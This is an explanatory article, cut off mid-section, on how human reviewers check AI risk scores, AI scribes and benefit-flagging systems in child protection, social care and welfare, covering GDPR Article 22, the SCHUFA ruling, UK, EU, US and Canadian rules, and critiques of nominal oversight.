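# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in child protection, social care and benefits

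## AI tools in welfare decisions and the people who review them

In human review of AI-assisted welfare decisions, a person checks an AI system's output before a public body acts on it. These are decisions about someone's protection, care or benefits, such as whether to investigate a family, how much home care to fund, or whether to stop a payment. The social workers, caseworkers and benefits officers who handle these cases, called practitioners here, have long worked from interviews, home visits and files. They now also use material produced by software. A hotline worker may see a number that estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care, and a social worker may receive a draft assessment that a program wrote from a recording of a home visit. The practitioner on the case is usually also the reviewer who must check the output.

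### What a wrong decision costs

In child protection, an agency that fails to act may leave a child with an adult who is hurting them. New York City set up its Administration for Children's Services in 1996 after a mother beat her six-year-old daughter to death, although relatives, neighbours and teachers had tried to warn officials. An agency can also do harm by stepping in. Defector, a news site sharply critical of the New York agency, reports that Davene Roseborough was physically and sexually abused while living in several foster homes between the ages of eight and 18. Her son later spent five years in foster care and was also abused. Defector does not blame an algorithm for either removal, but its account illustrates the harm a child can suffer when the state moves her somewhere worse.

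In adult social care, a council assesses what help an older or disabled person needs and decides what it will pay for. If the council underestimates the need, the person can be left unable to wash or eat properly, or their spouse can end up caring for them until the spouse's own health fails. Overestimating the need can steer the person into a care home unnecessarily, and it leaves less money for other people's care.

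A benefits officer who wrongly stops a payment can put a household behind on its rent within weeks. Paying someone who does not qualify often leaves them with a debt they cannot repay later. The Dutch tax administration, which used a risk model to help choose childcare benefit claims for checking, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents and demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros per family. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

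A false positive is a flag on a case where nothing is wrong, such as a fraud alert on a claimant who reported her income correctly. A false negative is a failure to flag a real problem, such as when a child is in danger but the family scores low because no agency has ever dealt with them.

### Four kinds of tool

A risk score is a number, computed from past records, that estimates how likely a future event is. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that favours such scores in child welfare, says an agency could use records of earlier reports that it did not investigate, emergency room visits, time in foster care, substance exposure at birth, domestic violence and contact with the criminal justice system. The New York agency's first model uses 279 variables and is based on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child, according to an investigation by the news organisation The Markup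 that Defector recounts. The variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and past involvement with the agency, even where the agency found no abuse or neglect.

An AI scribe records an assessment meeting, transcribes it and summarises it into a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, 2026). The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, a case study of one London borough, says part of the appeal is that social workers tend to take few notes during a visit so they can focus on the person, and then need longer to write the report. A scribe's draft can contain hallucinations, which are statements that nothing in the source supports. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recounts that social workers have caught drafts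 that falsely reported suicidal thoughts.

Practitioners can also give a language model years of case notes, letters and reports, perhaps with a question, and get back a summary or a set of relevant passages. The British government's first guidance on AI across children's and adults' social care lists searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support among the uses, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). In one respect, a file summary is harder to check than a scribe's draft. A social worker can compare the draft with their memory of the conversation, but someone who asks for a summary of a ten-year file, often because they have no time to read it, has no such memory to check it against.

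Systems that flag benefit claims use the details of each claim, often along with other government records, to produce a list for an officer to check for fraud or ineligibility. Some follow fixed rules, such as flagging a claim when declared income does not match tax data. Others learn patterns from past claims that turned out to be fraudulent. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used such a model on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit.

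Because most claimants are honest, even a fairly accurate flagging system can produce mostly false positives. If 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of the honest ones, it will flag 16 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones. An officer who treated every flag as proof of fraud would be wrong about six times in seven.

### How the Allegheny score works

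The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is probably the best-known risk score in child welfare. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using predictive risk models in 2016, according to the trade site StateScoop. Call screeners at the county's hotline use the tool only to decide whether to screen in a report of possible abuse or neglect, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. State law requires them to screen in the most serious allegations, so the score matters only for the rest.

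A team led by the researchers Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein developed the tool using reports that the county had received in earlier years. For each child in those reports, they gathered what the county's databases had held on the day of the call: earlier contact with child welfare and records from jails, juvenile probation, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The 2016 version also included receipt of public benefits. The team then looked at what happened next, above all whether the authorities placed the child in foster care within two years. A statistical procedure weighted each item by how well it helped to predict placement. Applying the same weights to a new call gives an estimated probability of placement for each child.

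The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 in place of that probability. The scale divides children into 20 equal-sized groups by estimated risk, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five per cent. When a report names several children, the screen shows only the highest score, so siblings who score 9 and 17 appear as a 17. The screener first takes the caller's account and looks into the family's history, then runs the tool and weighs the score against what the caller said. The default for scores at the top of the range is to investigate, though a supervisor can override it. An override is any decision that departs from what an AI output recommends or implies. The investigator who visits the family does not receive the score.

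The score doesn't take the caller's allegation into account, so a screener who has just heard a teacher describe bruises has information that the score leaves out. The score, however, draws on more records than anyone could read during a call. It predicts placement, which is a decision made by agencies and courts and only a stand-in for abuse, much of which is never recorded. If caseworkers in the past removed children too readily from some kinds of family, a model trained on their decisions will score similar families higher today.

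### What counts as review

Allegheny keeps a human in the loop, meaning that an AI output takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. The screener reads the score and then decides whether to send an investigator. Most rules on these tools call for similar review, but "human in the loop" can mean anything from a fresh look at the case to a click on "approve".

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to change the result. For example, a benefits officer may be able to see why the system flagged a claim, ring the claimant and release the payment that afternoon. Nominal review is a formal step with little chance of changing the result, as when an officer gets no reasons for a flag, has three minutes per case and must justify every release to a manager.

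Reviewers who have time and authority may still not check carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a social worker signs a fluent draft assessment without noticing that it leaves out a daughter's worry about her father's falls. Other reviewers show selective adherence, which means they follow a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. For example, a caseworker might cite high scores only for families she already distrusts.

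Defector reports that the New York agency has answered calls for public oversight of its algorithms by saying that they only prioritise cases for employees to review and make no final decisions. Public acceptance of digital scribes also depends on human review. The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School found, according to its slides, that people are "quite happy" with a digital scribe provided that a human checks the output, and that they strongly dislike having no human in the loop, especially in social care. But what the check should involve remains unsettled. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study spent a few minutes on a transcript or summary and others spent hours, and Parker concludes that it is unclear how much oversight these outputs need.

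### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

AI scribes have spread fastest. Parker reports that 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports a spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers, in which 40 per cent said they had used AI at their employer's direction and 24 per cent said they had used generative AI without being directed to. The sample is small, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The Department for Education acknowledged in its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, that it had "limited information" on the subject.

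Councils adopt AI scribes to save time, and the savings they report are large. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a trial with 20 staff in which practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. In Swindon's adult social care pilot, according to government figures in News Anyway, the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation itself fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The shorter conversations deserve more scrutiny than the faster write-ups, because social workers learn about the person through the conversation, and the time figures don't show whether they learned as much. The government cited the Swindon results on 20 November 2026, when it published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which is non-statutory guidance that applies only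 to England.

Individual examples are easier to find than totals for Scotland. In February 2026, CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, hosted a webinar that the head of social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council joined to describe frontline experience with AI transcription.

Risk scores are still rarer, and the most prominent examples are American. New York City introduced its first score in 2018 and now runs six algorithms, by Defector's count. Only a handful of US child welfare agencies have adopted predictive risk models, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

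Federal money may change that. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (28 May 2026), the Administration for Children and Families invited state, territorial and tribal agencies to compete for grants to build models on local data, train staff and evaluate the outcomes. It chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation, which will each get roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot. Some will use models to triage hotline calls, as Allegheny does, and others will work on foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. States outside the pilots can already claim federal funds for half of certain costs, so more agencies than these ten may adopt such models.

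### Records against judgement

Supporters of the tools begin with the weaknesses of unaided practice. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) says that most American agencies assess risk with manual questionnaires, which are slow to complete, leave room for human error and influence, and predict poorly. In this view, automated models treat similar cases alike and use information the agency already holds. The agency that published the brief also funds the pilots, so the brief is advocacy, but its premise that staff are under pressure is hard to dispute. New York's hotline takes more than 65,000 calls a year. In England, Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 hours at a computer or on paperwork and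 11 hours face to face with children and families. Almost a third spent no time on reflective practice, which means thinking back over their own cases.

Many practitioners welcome AI's help with paperwork but are warier of using it to make judgements. In Social Work England's survey, 83 per cent of respondents saw potential for AI to reduce the administrative burden, but only 48 per cent were optimistic about its capacity to aid decisions and 46 per cent about its capacity to identify risk and need. The wary object that a case cannot be judged from its records alone. A file holds what earlier officials noticed and thought worth writing down. It may leave out the grandmother who moved in last month, and it cannot convey how a child behaves when a parent enters the room.

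Critics add that the gaps in the records are not random. Stevie Glaberson, a former family defence lawyer quoted by Defector, points out that somebody chose whom to watch and what to note. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, calls risk algorithms self-fulfilling prophecies because an agency that mistakes poverty for neglect may well make the same mistake a year later if the family is still poor, and the model will then appear to have predicted correctly.

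This is a serious objection to judging a model by how well it predicts what agencies do. The model's consistency does not answer it, because a consistent error affects the same families every time. The objection does not show that unaided judgement is reliable, either. The caseworker in Wexler's example mistook poverty for neglect without an algorithm, and a tired screener with a long queue may overlook a record that matters. Supporters do not propose letting a model make the decision. Alex Adams, the federal official in charge of the grants, told StateScoop that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making", and FREOPP also wants trained professionals to make the final decisions. The two sides still disagree about how much a practitioner must find out for herself before the decision counts as her own.

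## What the law and professional rules require of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit does both. The article expressly includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their health, reliability or behaviour, so it covers risk scores about named people.

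### The word "solely"

Under joint guidelines that European data protection regulators issued in 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person approves it, so an agency cannot escape Article 22 by employing a clerk to click "approve". The regulators asked for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar position a year later. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (Data Protection Report, 2019). The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

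Some lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR more narrowly. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* excludes systems that only support a decision, such as one that calculates the probability that someone will reoffend as one indication for a human decision-maker. But Helbing also expects the decision-maker to have the power to review the result on its merits and to use that power. So even on this narrower reading, it isn't enough for an agency to have a procedure that lets staff disagree with the machine.

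### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions. New York's child welfare agency defends its algorithms in much the same way.

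The court considered Article 22's three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the term broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's computers produced that result automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on a finding by the German judges who had referred the case that the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when a score is too low. Because the score played a "determining role", the court held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

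This reasoning places the decision earlier, when the score is produced. Bank staff handle the application after that, so their involvement does not stop the score from being solely automated. The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how the score works.

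An automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person affected has not objected. The exceptions are for decisions necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A family under investigation has no contract with the welfare agency and is in a poor position to refuse consent, so the agency would normally need such a law. The court held that the law's safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention, to put one's own view and to challenge the decision.

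The Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2023) concluded on the day of the judgment that the ruling could be applied to many AI systems. It noted that banks and companies rely heavily on a score they cannot check. A hotline worker who sees a score on her screen may be relying on it in the same way.

### A child-protection score under the ruling

The GDPR does not apply in Pennsylvania, but if a child protection agency in an EU country used a score like Allegheny's, the score would probably count as a decision in the CJEU's broad sense, since it is also a computed probability about a person. The effect of an investigation is very likely significant, because it brings officials into a family's home and can end with a child's removal, although the CJEU has not ruled on such an investigation.

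It is harder to tell how strongly the screeners draw on the score. If supervisors almost never overrode Allegheny's default of investigating top-scoring families, a top score would work much as a low SCHUFA score does at a bank. Mid-range scores have no such default, so the same tool could make an automated decision about one family and only inform a human decision about another. Verfassungsblog raises the same difficulty with credit scores, which lenders use in different ways. It adds that the GDPR's duties to inform people apply before the processing, when the body that produces the score may not know how others will use it.

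An agency cannot measure how much screeners rely on the score just by counting how often they agree with it. If they investigate 95 of 100 top-scoring families, they may be following the score, or they may have heard 95 alarming calls. The CJEU did not explain how to tell these two cases apart, because it took the facts about the bank from the German court.

It is also unclear whether the ruling covers an agency that calculates its own scores. In the case before the court, one company produced the score and a bank acted on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection, but that is less of a concern when a single body does both and can explain its own model. Yet the court's broad reading of "decision" does not obviously depend on there being two organisations. An agency that buys scores from a vendor, without access to the weights, is in a position much closer to the bank's.

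Under recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, a solely automated measure of this kind "should not concern a child". A recital guides interpretation and is not binding in the way an article is, but an agency that wanted to automate decisions about children would have to explain why it was departing from recital 71.

The nearest public-sector case comes from Austria, where the public employment service developed an algorithm to categorise jobseekers (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). The data protection authority banned it in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service that December, and the authority appealed. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), decided two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) overturned the lower court's judgment and called for a fresh review, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm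 complies with GDPR* (2025). On 1 September 2025, the lower court again found the tool lawful because, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, advisers kept meaningful authority to decide and could override the score.

This helps agencies whose staff have real discretion. However, the 2020 ban had effectively shut the algorithm down, so the court had no long record of ordinary use that might have shown how often advisers departed from it. A child protection agency that has used a score for years would have such a record, which a court could ask to see.

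Breaching Article 22 can lead to a large fine. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending and deactivating drivers through unlawful automated decisions, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The CJEU gave the SCHUFA ruling after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but are not bound by it. Parliament has since replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*,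 2026).

The Act also relaxes the old prohibition, so a public body may now fully automate many significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes the new rules as a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Tighter limits remain for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. A body that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a legal basis for the decision. Child protection and adult care files often contain a lot of health information, so these limits will usually apply to them, but they may not apply to a benefit decision based only on income and rent.

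Hogan Lovells, a law firm, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while an organisation is making a decision, and if it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated. Human intervention is what a person can ask for after an automated decision. An officer who reopens a claim because the claimant complained is intervening, but that doesn't mean anyone reviewed the decision to stop the payments when it was first made.

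The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, published on 31 March 2026, sets out the test for human involvement. The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. She should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome, taking into account the data and factors behind the result. She should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a council reviewed only one in ten automated benefit refusals, the other nine would still be automated. Designing the system or entering the claimant's details doesn't count as human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

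The draft does not say how long a reviewer should have, so an officer with three minutes per case could meet every criterion on paper. It also excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a till that rejects certain payment cards. An agency could use that wording to argue that software makes no decision when it stops a benefit because recorded savings pass a fixed limit. The claimant would still lose the money, and the savings record may be wrong.

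An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises will seldom fall under these rules, because the social worker still decides. A tool that suggests what care someone qualifies for comes closer to doing so, because the ICO treats a conclusion reached through analysis as a decision if it may influence what others do. Data protection law applies to the scribe either way, and its general principles require personal data to be accurate, so a hallucinated report of suicidal thoughts is a problem even if it never affects a decision.

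The guidance is not settled. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. On 13 November 2026, the contents list of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still referred to forthcoming guidance on AI and automated decisions. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO's view in that report is that a decision can still fall under the rules even if a human has some involvement. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations that define what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

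### The EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, the test is whether a human took part in a decision. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers and users of an AI system to put the human reviewer in a position to do the job. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. They divide the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, so a county that builds its own risk score is both provider and deployer.

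Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely. Critics doubt that people can do all of this.

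Article 26 requires the deploying agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Unlike the ICO's draft, neither article requires the overseer to examine every output. An agency could comply with both articles even if its reviewer, though well trained and fully empowered to override the system, rarely did so.

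Whether a welfare tool is high-risk depends mainly on the list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This covers a model that helps to decide benefit claims, and most likely one that helps to decide who qualifies for home care. It probably also covers a fraud model that leads to repayment demands. The case is weaker for a model that only chooses which claims an officer checks first.

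The annex does not name child protection, so it is still uncertain whether hotline scores, perhaps the tool with the gravest consequences in welfare, are high-risk under the Act. A hotline score estimates danger to a child, not eligibility for a service, and the preamble's examples of social services cover illness, old age and housing but not protection from abuse. A court might still treat protection as an essential service, and an agency that used the same score to allocate places on a family support programme would find it harder to argue that the score falls outside the annex.

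AI scribes mostly fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Even in the areas the Act lists as high-risk, it exempts tools that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision, and plain transcription fits that description. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, so a scribe that also rated a person's level of need could lose it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For systems already in use, the Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply. The Act does not apply to English councils.

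### The United States and Canada

The main federal rule in the United States is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. "Principal basis" resembles the CJEU's "determining role", but it triggers management duties rather than a prohibition. A federal agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it. The agency must also provide human oversight suited to the use and give people affected a way to seek human review or appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

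The memorandum binds only federal agencies, not Allegheny County, New York City or the state agencies that run most American benefit programmes. The federal government could attach similar conditions to its grants for predictive models, but the memorandum does not do this by itself.

Some older federal rules do apply to the states. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. The person who decides must be impartial, must not have made the original decision, and must base the conclusion on the evidence at the hearing. For the food assistance programme SNAP, federal law generally requires that public employees hired under merit rules interview applicants and determine eligibility. Neither rule was written with AI in mind, and neither covers a hotline worker's decision to open an investigation.

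Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires more human involvement in decisions with more serious effects. It covers systems that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions about people or to support them, so an agency cannot avoid it by keeping an official in the process. The institution completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, from level I, for decisions that have little effect and are easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. A system may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

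The directive is easier to apply than the word "solely" because the institution sets the level before using the system, so nobody has to work out afterwards how much an officer relied on it. Its weakness is that a person can make the final decision by accepting a recommendation without thought. The directive also does not cover Canadian child protection agencies, because the provinces run those services.

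### What the profession asks

Social workers also answer to their own regulator, Social Work England, which can remove them from its register. Its professional standards, in force since 2019, apply whatever software an employer has bought. They require social workers to use information from a range of appropriate sources when they assess and analyse risk, and to keep accurate records that document how they arrived at a decision. A practitioner who signed an AI scribe's draft and could not explain its conclusions would struggle to meet the record-keeping requirement.

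The standards leave much for employers to settle. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025), a study commissioned by Social Work England, found that some employers promoted generative AI and gave guidance on it, some allowed it without guidance, and some did not let social workers use it in work with people. There was no national framework, and many social workers and employers were unsure how they could use the tools. Social work educators feared that relying on AI could erode critical thinking and professional decision-making. Rothera and Macdonald recommended a shared national approach and said that the professional standards would benefit from early review. The Department for Education's guidance of November 2026 has since provided a common, non-binding reference point.

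Stephenson and Samuel report in *AI in social work* that 2025 guidance from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a professional body, advises social workers to keep taking their own notes during assessments and to pay attention to non-verbal cues, because a tool may suggest actions without taking account of someone's tone of voice or body language. BASW also told practitioners not to enter sensitive personal information into generic tools without the person's explicit and informed consent. It says employers should provide training, assess the data protection risks and keep evaluating the tools. Government guidance from April 2024 recommends that only councils with advanced data capacity and technical expertise attempt predictive tools in children's social care, and treats predictions about individual children as higher risk.

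The ICO wants a reviewer to consider the data behind an output, but a benefits officer could do that by reading the same records the model used. If those records are wrong or incomplete, the officer and the model may make the same mistake. A social worker who has her own notes, as BASW advises, can notice that an AI draft has left something out. Neither data protection rules nor AI laws require the reviewer to collect such information, although child protection law separately imposes duties to see the child.

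James Arrowsmith, a partner at the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns in *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) that AI tools meant only to record evidence may be helping to form at least the fine detail of decisions. He is responding to the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that some practitioners use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans. He also cites Andrew Reece of BASW, who says that writing up notes can be a chance to reflect on a case. Arrowsmith accepts that an exhausted social worker typing up notes in the evening won't reflect much either, and suggests that employers set aside time for reflection when social workers use the tools.

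The table sets out what each rule asks for. Where a rule is silent, the employer has to decide.

| Rule | Information | Competence | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines and the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Enough to change the decision, under the guidelines | Power to change the decision | Before the decision; later review may not help if a score already determines the result |
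| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, with the ICO's draft guidance | The data and factors behind the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | Before it takes effect, in every case |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (high-risk systems only) | The system's capacities and limits, and the means to interpret its output | Necessary competence, training and support | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system | While the system is in use; duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 |
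| US memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies only) | Enough to interpret the output | Training for operators | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | No single point fixed; people affected can seek review or appeal afterwards |
| Canada's directive (federal institutions only) | Depends on the impact level | Training, with more at higher levels | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | At set points during the process and at the end |
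| Social Work England's standards | A range of appropriate sources | Continuing professional development | Professional judgement | Not specified; the record must document how the social worker reached the decision |
| BASW's guidance (advice only) | The social worker's own notes and non-verbal cues | Training from the employer | Not specified | During the assessment |

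## Deciding whether to use a tool and which steps a person must take

An agency has to decide whether to use a tool in a decision before it decides who will review the tool's output. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human review lead agencies to make the first choice badly, because people assume a reviewer will catch the tool's mistakes.

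### What 41 policies ask of people

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and the Allegheny tool. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, which usually means the freedom to override the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human input. They leave the word largely undefined, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the output, understand how the system produced it, and weigh all other relevant information.

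Green finds little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial tools, because a person already makes the final decision in fields such as child welfare. Agencies may also add a token reviewer to avoid them, though the SCHUFA ruling and Britain's new test have since made that harder. The right to ask for human intervention afterwards helps only claimants who know about it, and they may go without money while they wait.

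In experiments, people who were free to disagree with a system often rejected accurate predictions and accepted poor ones. London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrode their tools more readily, but often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

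Green's survey also suggests that the conditions for meaningful human input are often not met. Explanations sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system. People who saw a risk score also gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, without noticing. A social worker might therefore give more weight to the danger at home and less to how removal would affect the child.

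Most of this evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, so it may not apply fully to welfare offices. In the one child welfare evaluation that Green cites, Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. His claim that policymakers rarely checked is better supported, because none of the policies required an agency to test how well staff and the tool worked together before using it.

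### How oversight can protect a bad tool

Green's second claim is that promising human review makes faulty tools seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, its accuracy matters, and the judge's discretion doesn't make up for an inaccurate score.

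Welfare agencies use similar reasoning. Allegheny County said that its tool produces "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their discretion. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. The Austrian court that upheld the algorithm in 2025 relied on the advisers' power to override it, the kind of assurance Green distrusts.

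Oversight also affects who takes the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had himself put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green doesn't excuse the investigators, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible than those who had to use it.

Green would make agencies justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the tool. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. To trust the algorithm, the agency would need rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, public access to the code and training data, and an outcome that it can measure properly. Allegheny's score would be hard to justify on the last requirement because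 it predicts foster placement, not abuse itself.

If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, Green would leave the decision to people alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide largely on its own, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency would add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions. That research would start with members of the public in a laboratory, move on to practitioners, and continue as monitoring once the tool was in use.

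The agency would then publish its justification, and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

American states have since continued to write human review into their rules. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites new frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that combine review with measures such as inventories and impact assessments. Spatola, a social psychologist, welcomes these frameworks but warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgement just because they are present.

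### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. The Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to estimate their earnings each fortnight. If the estimate did not match the income the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income while out of work.

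Before Robodebt, compliance officers who saw a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. Under the automated scheme, the department wrote to the recipient instead, and if she did not supply usable records, the system applied the average. The department then raised the debt before any officer had seen evidence of her fortnightly earnings. Staff could enter payslips she produced later but could not abandon the averaging rule. She had to disprove a debt that might date from several years earlier.

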